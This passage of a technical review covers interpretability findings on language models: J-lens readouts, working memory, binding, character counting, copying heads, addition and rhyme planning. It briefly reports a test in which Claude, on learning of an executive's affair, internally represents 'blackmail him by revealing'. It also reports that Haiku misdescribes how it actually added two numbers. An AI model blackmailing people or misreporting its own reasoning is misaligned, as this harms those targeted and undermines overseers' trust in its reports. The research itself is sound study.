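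The other 90% also carries information. Gurnee and colleagues scored SAE features by how sharply each one pointed to a few tokens through the lens. After they excluded features that mainly promote the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed their threshold. The lowest-scoring features mostly tracked details of form, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

Twenty-five active vectors can also represent fewer than twenty-five separate ideas. After the model read the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". To better estimate the number of separate ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which list words were among the lens's top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared, however long the list became.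 At any single layer, only one or two did.

When all the words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared in the lens within the first few items, including words the model hadn't processed yet. The model can't have stored those words, so it was probably representing the category, which the lens shows as many of its members. When a list changed from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared from the lens after one colour. Within a category, words stayed in the lens long after the model had processed them, so their disappearance seems to depend more on a change of topic than on how long ago they appeared.

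In their part of the commentary, Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the figure of 25 is too high as a count of ideas, because several tokens may describe different aspects of one object.

Some pairs of contents also interfere with each other more than others. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. Two unrelated concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance (46% observed, 53% expected). A concept and the answer to a sum shared a token much less often than expected (9% observed, 29% expected). The competition affected the sum more, and its answer reached the lens's top five on 72% of trials instead of 95%. So the limit seems to depend on what the model does with the contents as well as on how many there are.

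### How the weights spread its contents

A concept written into the residual stream is available to every later layer at that position, but those layers might ignore it. To see whether the model's weights favour J-space content, Gurnee and colleagues passed single directions $v$ of length one through the next MLP and compared the size of the output with that for random directions $u$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}(v) \rVert}{\text{median}_u\, \lVert \text{MLP}(u) \rVert}$$

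The gain for J-lens vectors was about 1 in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle, and fell again near the end. For the directions that individual neurons write to, it stayed at about 1 throughout.

Part of this tenfold gain may come from how the lens selects its vectors. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues showed that the J-lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, and a high gain in the next MLP can make a change grow. The measurement also feeds the MLP each direction in isolation, whereas in real use the MLP receives it mixed with the rest of the activation.

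Gurnee and colleagues also studied individual neurons. They sorted SAE features into six equal groups by how closely each aligned with the J-space, then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. Early in the middle layers, the most aligned group contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the least aligned group for 6%. For output weights, the preference for the most aligned group was strongest later in the middle layers. Many neurons therefore seem able to read from the J-space soon after it forms, and writing to it peaks later.

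To study transfer between token positions, Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads that strongly amplify J-lens vectors and also keep them distinct, since a head that turned "France" into a mixture of countries would be a poor relay. They selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers and removed them, then compared the result with removing random heads from the same layers:

- At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, against 86% with random heads removed.
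- The model's top prediction for the next token changed at 5% of positions, against 2%.
- The model reported an implanted word at a rate of 9%, down from 54%. Removing random heads didn't lower the rate.

The fall from 54% to 9% is the most convincing of these structural results. The researchers chose the heads from their weights alone, and removing those heads disrupted a behaviour that depends on carrying a concept from the user's message to the reply, with little damage to ordinary prediction.

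### Nanda's replication and the working-memory account

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results vary:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word the model will report | Weak but positive effect |
| Similarity of lens vectors across layers | Blocks appear, but less cleanly, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
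| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediates in multilingual prompts and misspelt words | Replicated |
| Intermediates in word association | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step recall matters most because it is what we would expect if the swap worked only by altering the answer. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. He had to use facts that Qwen could combine, and some pairs, such as France and Paris, may be related by a simple direction. He thinks the rhyme and arithmetic experiments may have failed because the experimenters made mistakes or because the model was weaker. These explanations are plausible, but until someone tests them with harder questions, the best evidence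 for intermediate steps comes from Claude models, whose weights outside researchers can't inspect.

Nanda explains the results without a theory from neuroscience. A model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to represent the 7 somewhere. All information passes between layers through the residual stream, so the 7 has to be there, probably as a direction. He calls the space of these intermediate results a working memory.

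He then explains why a concept might have one consistent direction. Many circuits can produce "basketball", for instance by recalling facts about different players, and many others can use it. If they all share one direction, the model doesn't need a separate connection for each pair of circuits, much as programmers define one interface that many programs can call. A concept that only one circuit writes and only one other reads doesn't need a shared direction, so the lens might miss it.

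It is less obvious why these directions should be related to output words. Among other explanations, Nanda suggests that the circuits can use any direction for a concept, as long as they all use the same one. Some of the circuits that use "basketball" lead the model to say it, so training keeps pushing the concept slightly towards the direction that promotes the word. Pushes in other directions vary from prompt to prompt and cancel out. On this account, the J-space only approximates the working memory, and the concepts in that memory need not all match a token.

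A result from Gurnee and colleagues supports his last point. Early in the middle layers, the SAE features most aligned with the J-space had an even higher MLP gain than the J-lens vectors. The features may therefore lie closer to the directions the model uses.

Nanda thinks there is overwhelming evidence for some kind of working memory. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about its structure, including the measurements of capacity and broadcast, because they may have other explanations and may not hold in other models. He takes no firm position on whether this memory resembles the brain's global workspace.

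### When an intermediate arrives too late

Information in a shared format helps only if a later layer has learned to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch to study how this can fail. Their main model had eight layers and learned 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. It also learned 273,600 two-step combinations of these facts, but the combinations used only 95% of them. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

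With enough training, the model answered new combinations correctly if the second fact came from the 95%, whichever group the first fact came from. When the second fact came from the 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model had learned each fact separately.

Suppose a model has learned "a spider has eight legs" only from sentences that contain the word "spider". The word enters at the first layer, so the lower layers can retrieve the number of legs, and the upper layers only have to carry the answer to the output. In the question about webs, the lower layers first have to work out that the animal is a spider. By then, the layers that could retrieve the number of legs have already run.

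Zhang and colleagues checked each part of this account. The logit lens showed the intermediate entity by layer 5, and the final answer became more probable only after that layer. They then replaced the entity's activation at layer 5 with the same entity's activation from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, even if the replacement came from one of the 5%. The intermediate entity was therefore in a consistent format, and the failure had to come from the layers that should have used it.

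The layers above layer 5 did very little on single-fact questions. A linear map could predict the final layer's activation from layer 5 almost perfectly, as we would expect if the upper layers were only passing on an answer. The same kind of map did much worse on two-step questions.

Training the upper layers to look up the missing facts from internal activations improved the results. A more elegant solution was to make the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that every activation goes through the same layers twice. The second pass can then use an intermediate result from the first to look up facts stored in those layers. On questions whose second fact came from the 5%, accuracy rose to 97% if the first fact came from the 95%, and to 84% if both came from the 5%. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. Weight sharing also made the intermediate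 result more like an ordinary input. Its similarity to the first-layer activation of the entity's own token rose from about 0 to 0.81.

These models are tiny, and Claude answers many two-step questions without any such loop. Its training text probably uses common facts in so many contexts that its later layers learn them too. If so, Claude would be more likely to fail when the second step needs a rare fact, even when the lens shows the right intermediate result. Lens readouts call for caution because a concept can be present, correct and in the usual format at a depth where the model can't use it.

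### Which concept goes with which

The model must represent how concepts relate to each other in some way, though a J-lens readout doesn't show this. If an activation were just the sum of one vector per concept, "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" would give identical activations, and no later layer could recover who sees whom.

A swap can't show how the model distinguishes "actor" from "chef" if the activation contains equal amounts of both. Exchanging the amounts then changes nothing, because $\sigma(c) = c$.

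*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) argues for an older idea called the tensor product representation. Each concept, or filler, has a vector, and so does each role it can play. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table. The whole representation is the sum of these tables.

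Let "actor" be $(1, 0)$ and "chef" be $(0, 1)$, and let the roles of subject and object also be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

$$\text{actor sees chef} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{chef sees actor} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A plain sum would give $(1, 1)$ for both sentences. A later layer finds the subject by multiplying the table by the subject's role vector. This gives $(1, 0)$, or "actor", for the first sentence and $(0, 1)$, or "chef", for the second.

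Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They trained an encoder, followed by a linear map, to reconstruct a model's activation at the full stop from three filler-role pairs. The reconstructions explained over 60% of the variance in activations from Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and over 90% in models designed to represent whole sentences.

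This shows that the activations carry information about roles in a fairly simple form, but not that the models bind concepts by this method. A model with unrelated directions for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" could produce activations that fit just as well, because any sum of tensor products is also a sum of one vector per word-role pair. Zhang and McCoy's main objection to separate directions is that ordinary language would need far too many of them. A better test would leave some word-role pairs out of the fitting, such as "chef" as an object, and then check whether the encoder predicts their activations correctly.

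They also fitted whole activations, of which the J-space is a small part. The model may keep the binding outside the J-space, or may keep some of it in the token positions, for example by storing "tall" at the position of "man" and "short" at the position of "woman".

Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens can return phrases instead of single tokens. They train one model to turn phrases into vectors, then train another to find phrases whose vectors add up to a given activation. On a test in which Claude discovers an executive's affair, the lens returned "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". These phrases indicate who does what, but a language model wrote them and could have supplied the grammar itself. To show that the structure comes from the activation, researchers would have to reverse the roles in the activation without changing its concepts, then check whether the roles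 in the returned phrases also reverse.

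## Processing that does without reportable representations

A model that reads a Spanish passage can use its knowledge of the language to name that language or write the next sentence. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether both tasks depend on the J-space, the small part of an activation that a few J-lens vectors can express. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. On the tokens of the question about each passage, they swapped the true language's lens vector with another language's.

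| Task | Normal answer | Answer after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

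Across the eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two hardly changed. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, so the readout alone could not show which tasks used it.

The swap didn't change the passage's tokens, so the model could still get the true language from them by attention. It could also have done this when naming the language, but there it followed the swapped label, so the tasks seem to draw on different information. The result for the inserted sentence is harder to interpret. The model might represent "the language changes here" with other words, possibly also in the J-space, that swapping "Spanish" for "French" would not affect. The experiment does show that detecting the inserted sentence doesn't depend on the label for the passage's language.

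In a related test, the model read the same text after one of two questions. The name of a relevant property, such as "past" or "adjective", appeared in the lens at several positions when the question asked for the property, but rarely or never when it asked for the next word. The model's output fit the property in both cases. For instance, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

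Gurnee and colleagues also built probes for properties of a text, such as its tense or programming language, and removed the J-space component from them. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the lens but left the probe for Python code near its baseline.

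### Counting characters to break a line

To wrap text at a fixed width, a model has to know how many characters the current line holds, although tokens don't come with character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

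The character count comes from attention heads in the first two layers. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough count of tokens, which the head converts to characters at about four per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads cover different stretches of the line. Five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variance in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers explain 97%.

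The model represents the number of characters on a line along a twisting curve, formed by the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in these averages. Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with wider ranges for larger counts. If the model instead stored the count as the length of a single vector, neighbouring counts would be too close together unless the largest vectors were enormous.

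The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which the model represents at the line breaks in a similar way. Suppose both lie on a clock face, with 6 degrees per character. The dot product of two arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. If an attention head first rotates the count forward by 30 degrees, its score with $r$ characters left is

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(6^\circ \times (r - 5)\big)$$

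The score is highest with five characters left, whether the line holds 45 of 50 characters or 35 of 40, and it is zero with 20 left. If count and width were each represented by a single number, their product would keep growing along the line instead of peaking near the end.

This head alone can't distinguish having no characters left from having ten left, because it gives 0.87 in both cases. A second head that rotates by 60 degrees gives 0.5 and 1, so the two heads together can distinguish the cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku has sets of about three such heads, with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier built from this geometry separated line breaks from other tokens with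 a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance.

Interventions support the account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues also noticed that some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

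The later J-space study gave Sonnet 4.5 this task on eleven passages. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke lines at about the right place, and the lens showed essentially no numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage and the model answered 46. When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model answered only "F". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed these answers to 65 and "S" but did not move the line break.

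Swapping "forty" and "sixty" did not move the line break, but this adds little to the evidence from the readout. If neither word is active, exchanging them changes almost nothing, so the swap had to fail. In the Spanish passages, by contrast, the label was present and the model did not use it. The interventions on Haiku 3.5's curve are better evidence that the model breaks lines without number words, although Haiku 3.5 is older and may not count exactly as Sonnet 4.5 does.

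We also don't know how a count gets from the curve into the J-space when it's needed to answer a question. Gurnee and colleagues suspect something like selective attention but haven't identified the mechanism.

Work on open models suggests that these counting codes are common but not universal. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping set-up and found SAE features each active over a limited range of positions. Automatically generated labels often missed these features' role in counting, so a search by label could overlook them. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The representations were clean one-dimensional curves when the model could read the quantity from the token itself, but higher-dimensional or incoherent when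 it had to combine information across positions. Haiku's character count also combines information across positions, yet its curve is tidy, which may depend on how much wrapped text the model saw in training.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Models can repeat a string of random tokens that they have never seen before. They do this with induction heads, which work together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text contains "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The earlier head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of "ax" records "w". When "w" appears again, the induction head attends to the position that recorded "w" and raises the score of "ax" as the next token.

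This can't be how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", because the tokens don't correspond one to one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. Each prompt contained a sequence of random tokens ending in a multi-token word, followed by the same sequence cut off after the word's first token. They took each head's output from the position before the word and patched it into a run with a different first half of the prompt. If this raised the probability of the word's second token, the head was probably carrying the whole word, since an ordinary induction head would promote only the first. They ranked the token-copying heads separately, by how much each raised the probability of the next random token.

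The two rankings overlapped little in any of the four models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Word-copying heads, which the researchers call concept induction heads, were mostly in the early-to-middle layers and tended to attend to the last token of the word to be copied. This fits the earlier finding that models assemble a word's meaning at its last token. Token-copying heads attended to the next token to be copied and were more common in late layers.

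Removing each set of heads had different effects on lists of ten words that the model had to copy or transform:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Largely unaffected |
| Copying random tokens | Unaffected | Fails |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

These results are for Llama-2-7b. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing the token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b. Models can still copy English words after either removal because both routes can copy them.

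With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences that it should have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form that did the same thing. Feucht, Todd and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury can lead someone to read "canary" as "parrot". (The brain also has a dorsal route for repeating speech, which is a looser parallel.)

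The concept heads carry meanings that aren't tied to one language. When the researchers patched the outputs of 80 of them from a Spanish-to-Italian translation into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching a different group of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the meaning.

This shows that a model can move text from input to output without representing its meaning. The experiments predate the J-lens, so they don't show which route uses the J-space. A copied token should appear in the lens, at least in the last layers, because the model can say it. But if the concept heads carry J-space content, removing the J-space should damage translation more than verbatim copying. A direct test would be to check whether these heads are also the ones that relay J-lens vectors between positions.

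### Adding two numbers

Using attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" through parallel pathways. One pathway estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another uses a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" to determine that the answer ends in 5. The only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95, so an imprecise estimate and an exact last digit are enough to find the sum.

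When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens, as taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between this explanation and the model's actual computation to training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, and training did not require those explanations to match the method it developed as its weights were adjusted to produce correct answers.

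Another reason may be that reports depend on the J-space, in which case the model can't accurately report steps that never enter it. The first addition in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 seems to be such a step in Sonnet 4.5. The last addition is less clear, because swapping the 7 made the matching new answer much more likely, though not the top one. The 2 never appeared in the lens as a separate number, only as part of "doubled". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may similarly combine "+7" into one operation, which the lens would miss because no single token means "add seven". So a number may be missing from the lens partly because the lens's vocabulary is limited to single tokens.

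Other researchers describe addition geometrically. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines steady growth with rotation, and add them with what it calls the Clock algorithm. On a dial with ten positions, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. The formula

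$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

and its counterpart for the sine give the new position from the coordinates of the two numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* similarly describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations, using the example of finding the month six months after August.

These accounts may be compatible with the pathways in Haiku. A circle with ten positions gives the last digit, and steady growth along the helix gives the approximate size. Discrete features can also be pieces of a continuous curve, as they were for line lengths. But the studies cover different models, and nobody has shown that Haiku's features lie on such a helix.

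### What survives when the J-space is removed

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole in Sonnet 4.5. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, and widened the band to strengthen the ablation. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply be deleting the word the model was about to produce.

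Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The predictions that did change often required the model to infer something about the wider context, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. The ablated model stayed fluent but gave a more generic continuation.

The researchers then tested ablation on fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation barely affected performance on five of them. On seven, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 performed well below the smaller Haiku 4.5, which was not ablated.

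| Almost unaffected | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Open trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Two-step reasoning |
| Classifying sentiment | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) | Summarisation |
| | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

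The other two tasks used the same maths problems (GSM8K), one with written reasoning and one without. Ablation did much less damage when the model could write out its steps.

Performance fell on translation but held up on finding an answer in a passage, as we would expect if concept heads carry J-space content and token heads don't. This is only loose support, since the models differ and finding an answer involves more than copying it.

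### Can we predict which tasks need it?

Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model needs the J-space to pass an intermediate result to whichever circuit the context requires, but not for automatic processing. The language and line-length experiments fit this proposal well, but the results on the fourteen tasks fit it less well. The researchers describe one-step factual recall as automatic. Multiple-choice knowledge questions survived, but open trivia questions did not, even though many of those also need only one fact.

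The format of the answer could explain this difference. In all five tasks where performance held up, the answer is one of a few options or labels, or a piece of the given text, whereas in all seven where it dropped, the model has to produce the answer itself. The ablation spared only candidates for the next token, so it could have removed words the model was preparing for later in its answer. That would damage a sonnet or a translation even if the reasoning behind it were intact. The swaps on two-step questions also show that some reasoning uses the J-space, so this objection applies mainly to the other tasks. Running the trivia questions as multiple choice, and the multiple-choice questions without their options, would help separate the two explanations.

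"Automatic" is also hard to define in advance. Finding the odd one out feels deliberate to a person, yet the model could still do it without the J-space. Translation got worse without it, even though language models have had a great deal of practice at translating. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. That would be a reasonable use of the word, but it would make the rule that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition.

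Automatic processing doesn't have to be limited to one context either. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't mention addition, for instance when the model predicts a journal's year of publication from its volume number. If this happens outside the J-space too, a model can reuse a circuit in new settings without representing the circuit's inputs in a reportable form.

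Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. Researchers could make the rule testable by training small models on invented facts, varying how often the models practise particular combinations, and measuring whether more practice makes them rely less on the J-space. Until then, researchers have to test each task by intervening on the J-space, and a model that can still do the task may be relying on concepts missing from the lens's vocabulary.

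## From concepts to the next token in the late layers

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". Their attribution graph shows two paths to this answer. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths lead to features that raise the score of the token "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps here, but also uses a shortcut that doesn't go through "Texas".

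An attribution graph partly describes the transcoders, so they tested the account on the model itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the features for "Texas" and for saying "Austin", but hardly affected those for saying a capital. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital and for saying "Austin", but hardly affected "Texas".
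- Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a version of the prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention. The changed answers are the best evidence here, because the method holds part of the network fixed, which forced some of the effects on other features to match the graph.

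### What activates a feature and what it makes the model say

The "Texas" features are named after the text that activates them. The features for saying "Austin" are easier to describe by their effect on the output, so researchers call them output features. For many features, neither description is enough on its own. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but that makes the model write about war when strengthened. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

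To label a feature automatically, researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate the feature most and have it write a description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this with two methods based on output. The first applies the logit lens to the feature's direction instead of to an activation, and a language model then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second strengthens the feature on 32 random text snippets and bases the description on the tokens whose logits change most.

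The descriptions were tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written while the feature was strengthened and two written while random features were strengthened. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

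Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those based on output usually did better on the output test, by as much as 15% to 30%. Combining the methods worked best, and on Gemma-2 2B the combinations beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. Even so, the best output scores were only about 66% for residual stream features and 45% to 50% for MLP features. A single MLP changes the residual stream only a little, which may make its features harder to steer with.

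The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For another 23, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for the remaining 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together.

Output descriptions can also help find inputs for "dead" features, which no text in a dataset activates. Using prompts built from these descriptions and their tokens, the researchers activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features that they tried, but only 9% of the dead MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token. These results show that the features can be active, but are weak evidence that they do anything in ordinary text.

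Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two scores. Both start from a feature's top 20 tokens under the logit lens. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most that are also on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token from the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

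$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Researchers scored 100 features per layer in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features in between scored low on both, which fits the idea that middle layers do intermediate work. However, both scores depend on the logit lens, which often fails to show what middle layers represent.

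The difference matters for steering. A feature in layer 8 of one model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it had no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

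With all the sampled features, a steered text of up to 20 tokens contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. With only the features that had an output score of at least 0.9, it contained 1.1 to 1.4. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success both count words from the same list. A fairer test is AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered replies on whether they include the concept, read fluently and follow the instruction. These are the results for two layers of Gemma-2 9B:

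| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues found that choosing features by output score improved the result by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with their own repetition of the original experiment. The nearly threefold improvement they report is relative to the original result. The choice of features matters, though prompting still works much better.

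*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. An SAE can split one concept over several features, and features close to a probe's direction for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well, even if they weren't among the highest-scoring.

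### Promoting and suppressing tokens

Individual neurons can also promote tokens. A neuron with activation $a$ and output weights $w$ adds $aw$ to the residual stream. If we ignore the layers after it and the final rescaling, it changes the logits by

$$a\,W_U w$$

This change may be close to zero for most tokens. Researchers call a neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the scores of a small, related set of tokens, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers them. Lad and colleagues base the last two of their four stages on counts of these neurons, and they find that suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons near the end of the model.

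Suppression can make a model more confident without changing the top token's logit. In the toy vocabulary from the acronym example, "dag", "dig" and "n" had logits of 4, 3 and 1, which gave "dag" a probability of 71%. If a suppression neuron lowers "dig" by 2, "dag" still has a logit of 4, but its probability rises to 91%. Suppression can also make a model less confident. Lowering "dag" by 1 instead would leave it tied with "dig" at 47%.

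Removing content that affects no token directly can also sharpen the distribution, because the model rescales the final vector before computing the logits. Suppose the final vector is $(3, 4)$, where the first number promotes "dag" and the second stores information that is no longer useful. Rescaling the vector to length one gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a late layer removes the second number first, rescaling gives $(1, 0)$, and the contribution to "dag" grows from 0.6 to 1. This may partly explain why late layers remove features that no longer help the prediction.

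J-lens readouts switch from concepts to the next token at about the same stage, which is where Gurnee and colleagues' motor regime begins. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence containing the word "crookedly". At the token "ook", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, then ranked "edly", the next piece of the word, first in the last few layers. When the model had to count to five and introspect, the lens also showed "thoughts", "halfway" and "done" before it switched to the next number.

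By construction, the J-lens has to show the token the model is about to produce when it is applied close to the output, because the average Jacobian approaches the identity matrix there. How late and how abruptly the switch happens is more informative. The word "orange" may still be in the residual stream after the switch, only with a lower score than "edly".

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

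A model can also represent a word many tokens before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, though they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

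These features also affected the words in between. The graph for "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "a powerful habit" instead. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for instance, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, steering towards "green" worked only at the line break.

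"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined. The learned dictionary may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar effect with the J-lens. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. This looks like planning, because the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. But "morning" and "light" often occur together, so the vector for "light" might also raise the score of "morning" directly. Arad and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma, which wrote "lenses" when they steered it with a feature for "contact". One example isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Nanda also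 tried to reproduce the rhyme experiment on Qwen and failed.

### How common is planning?

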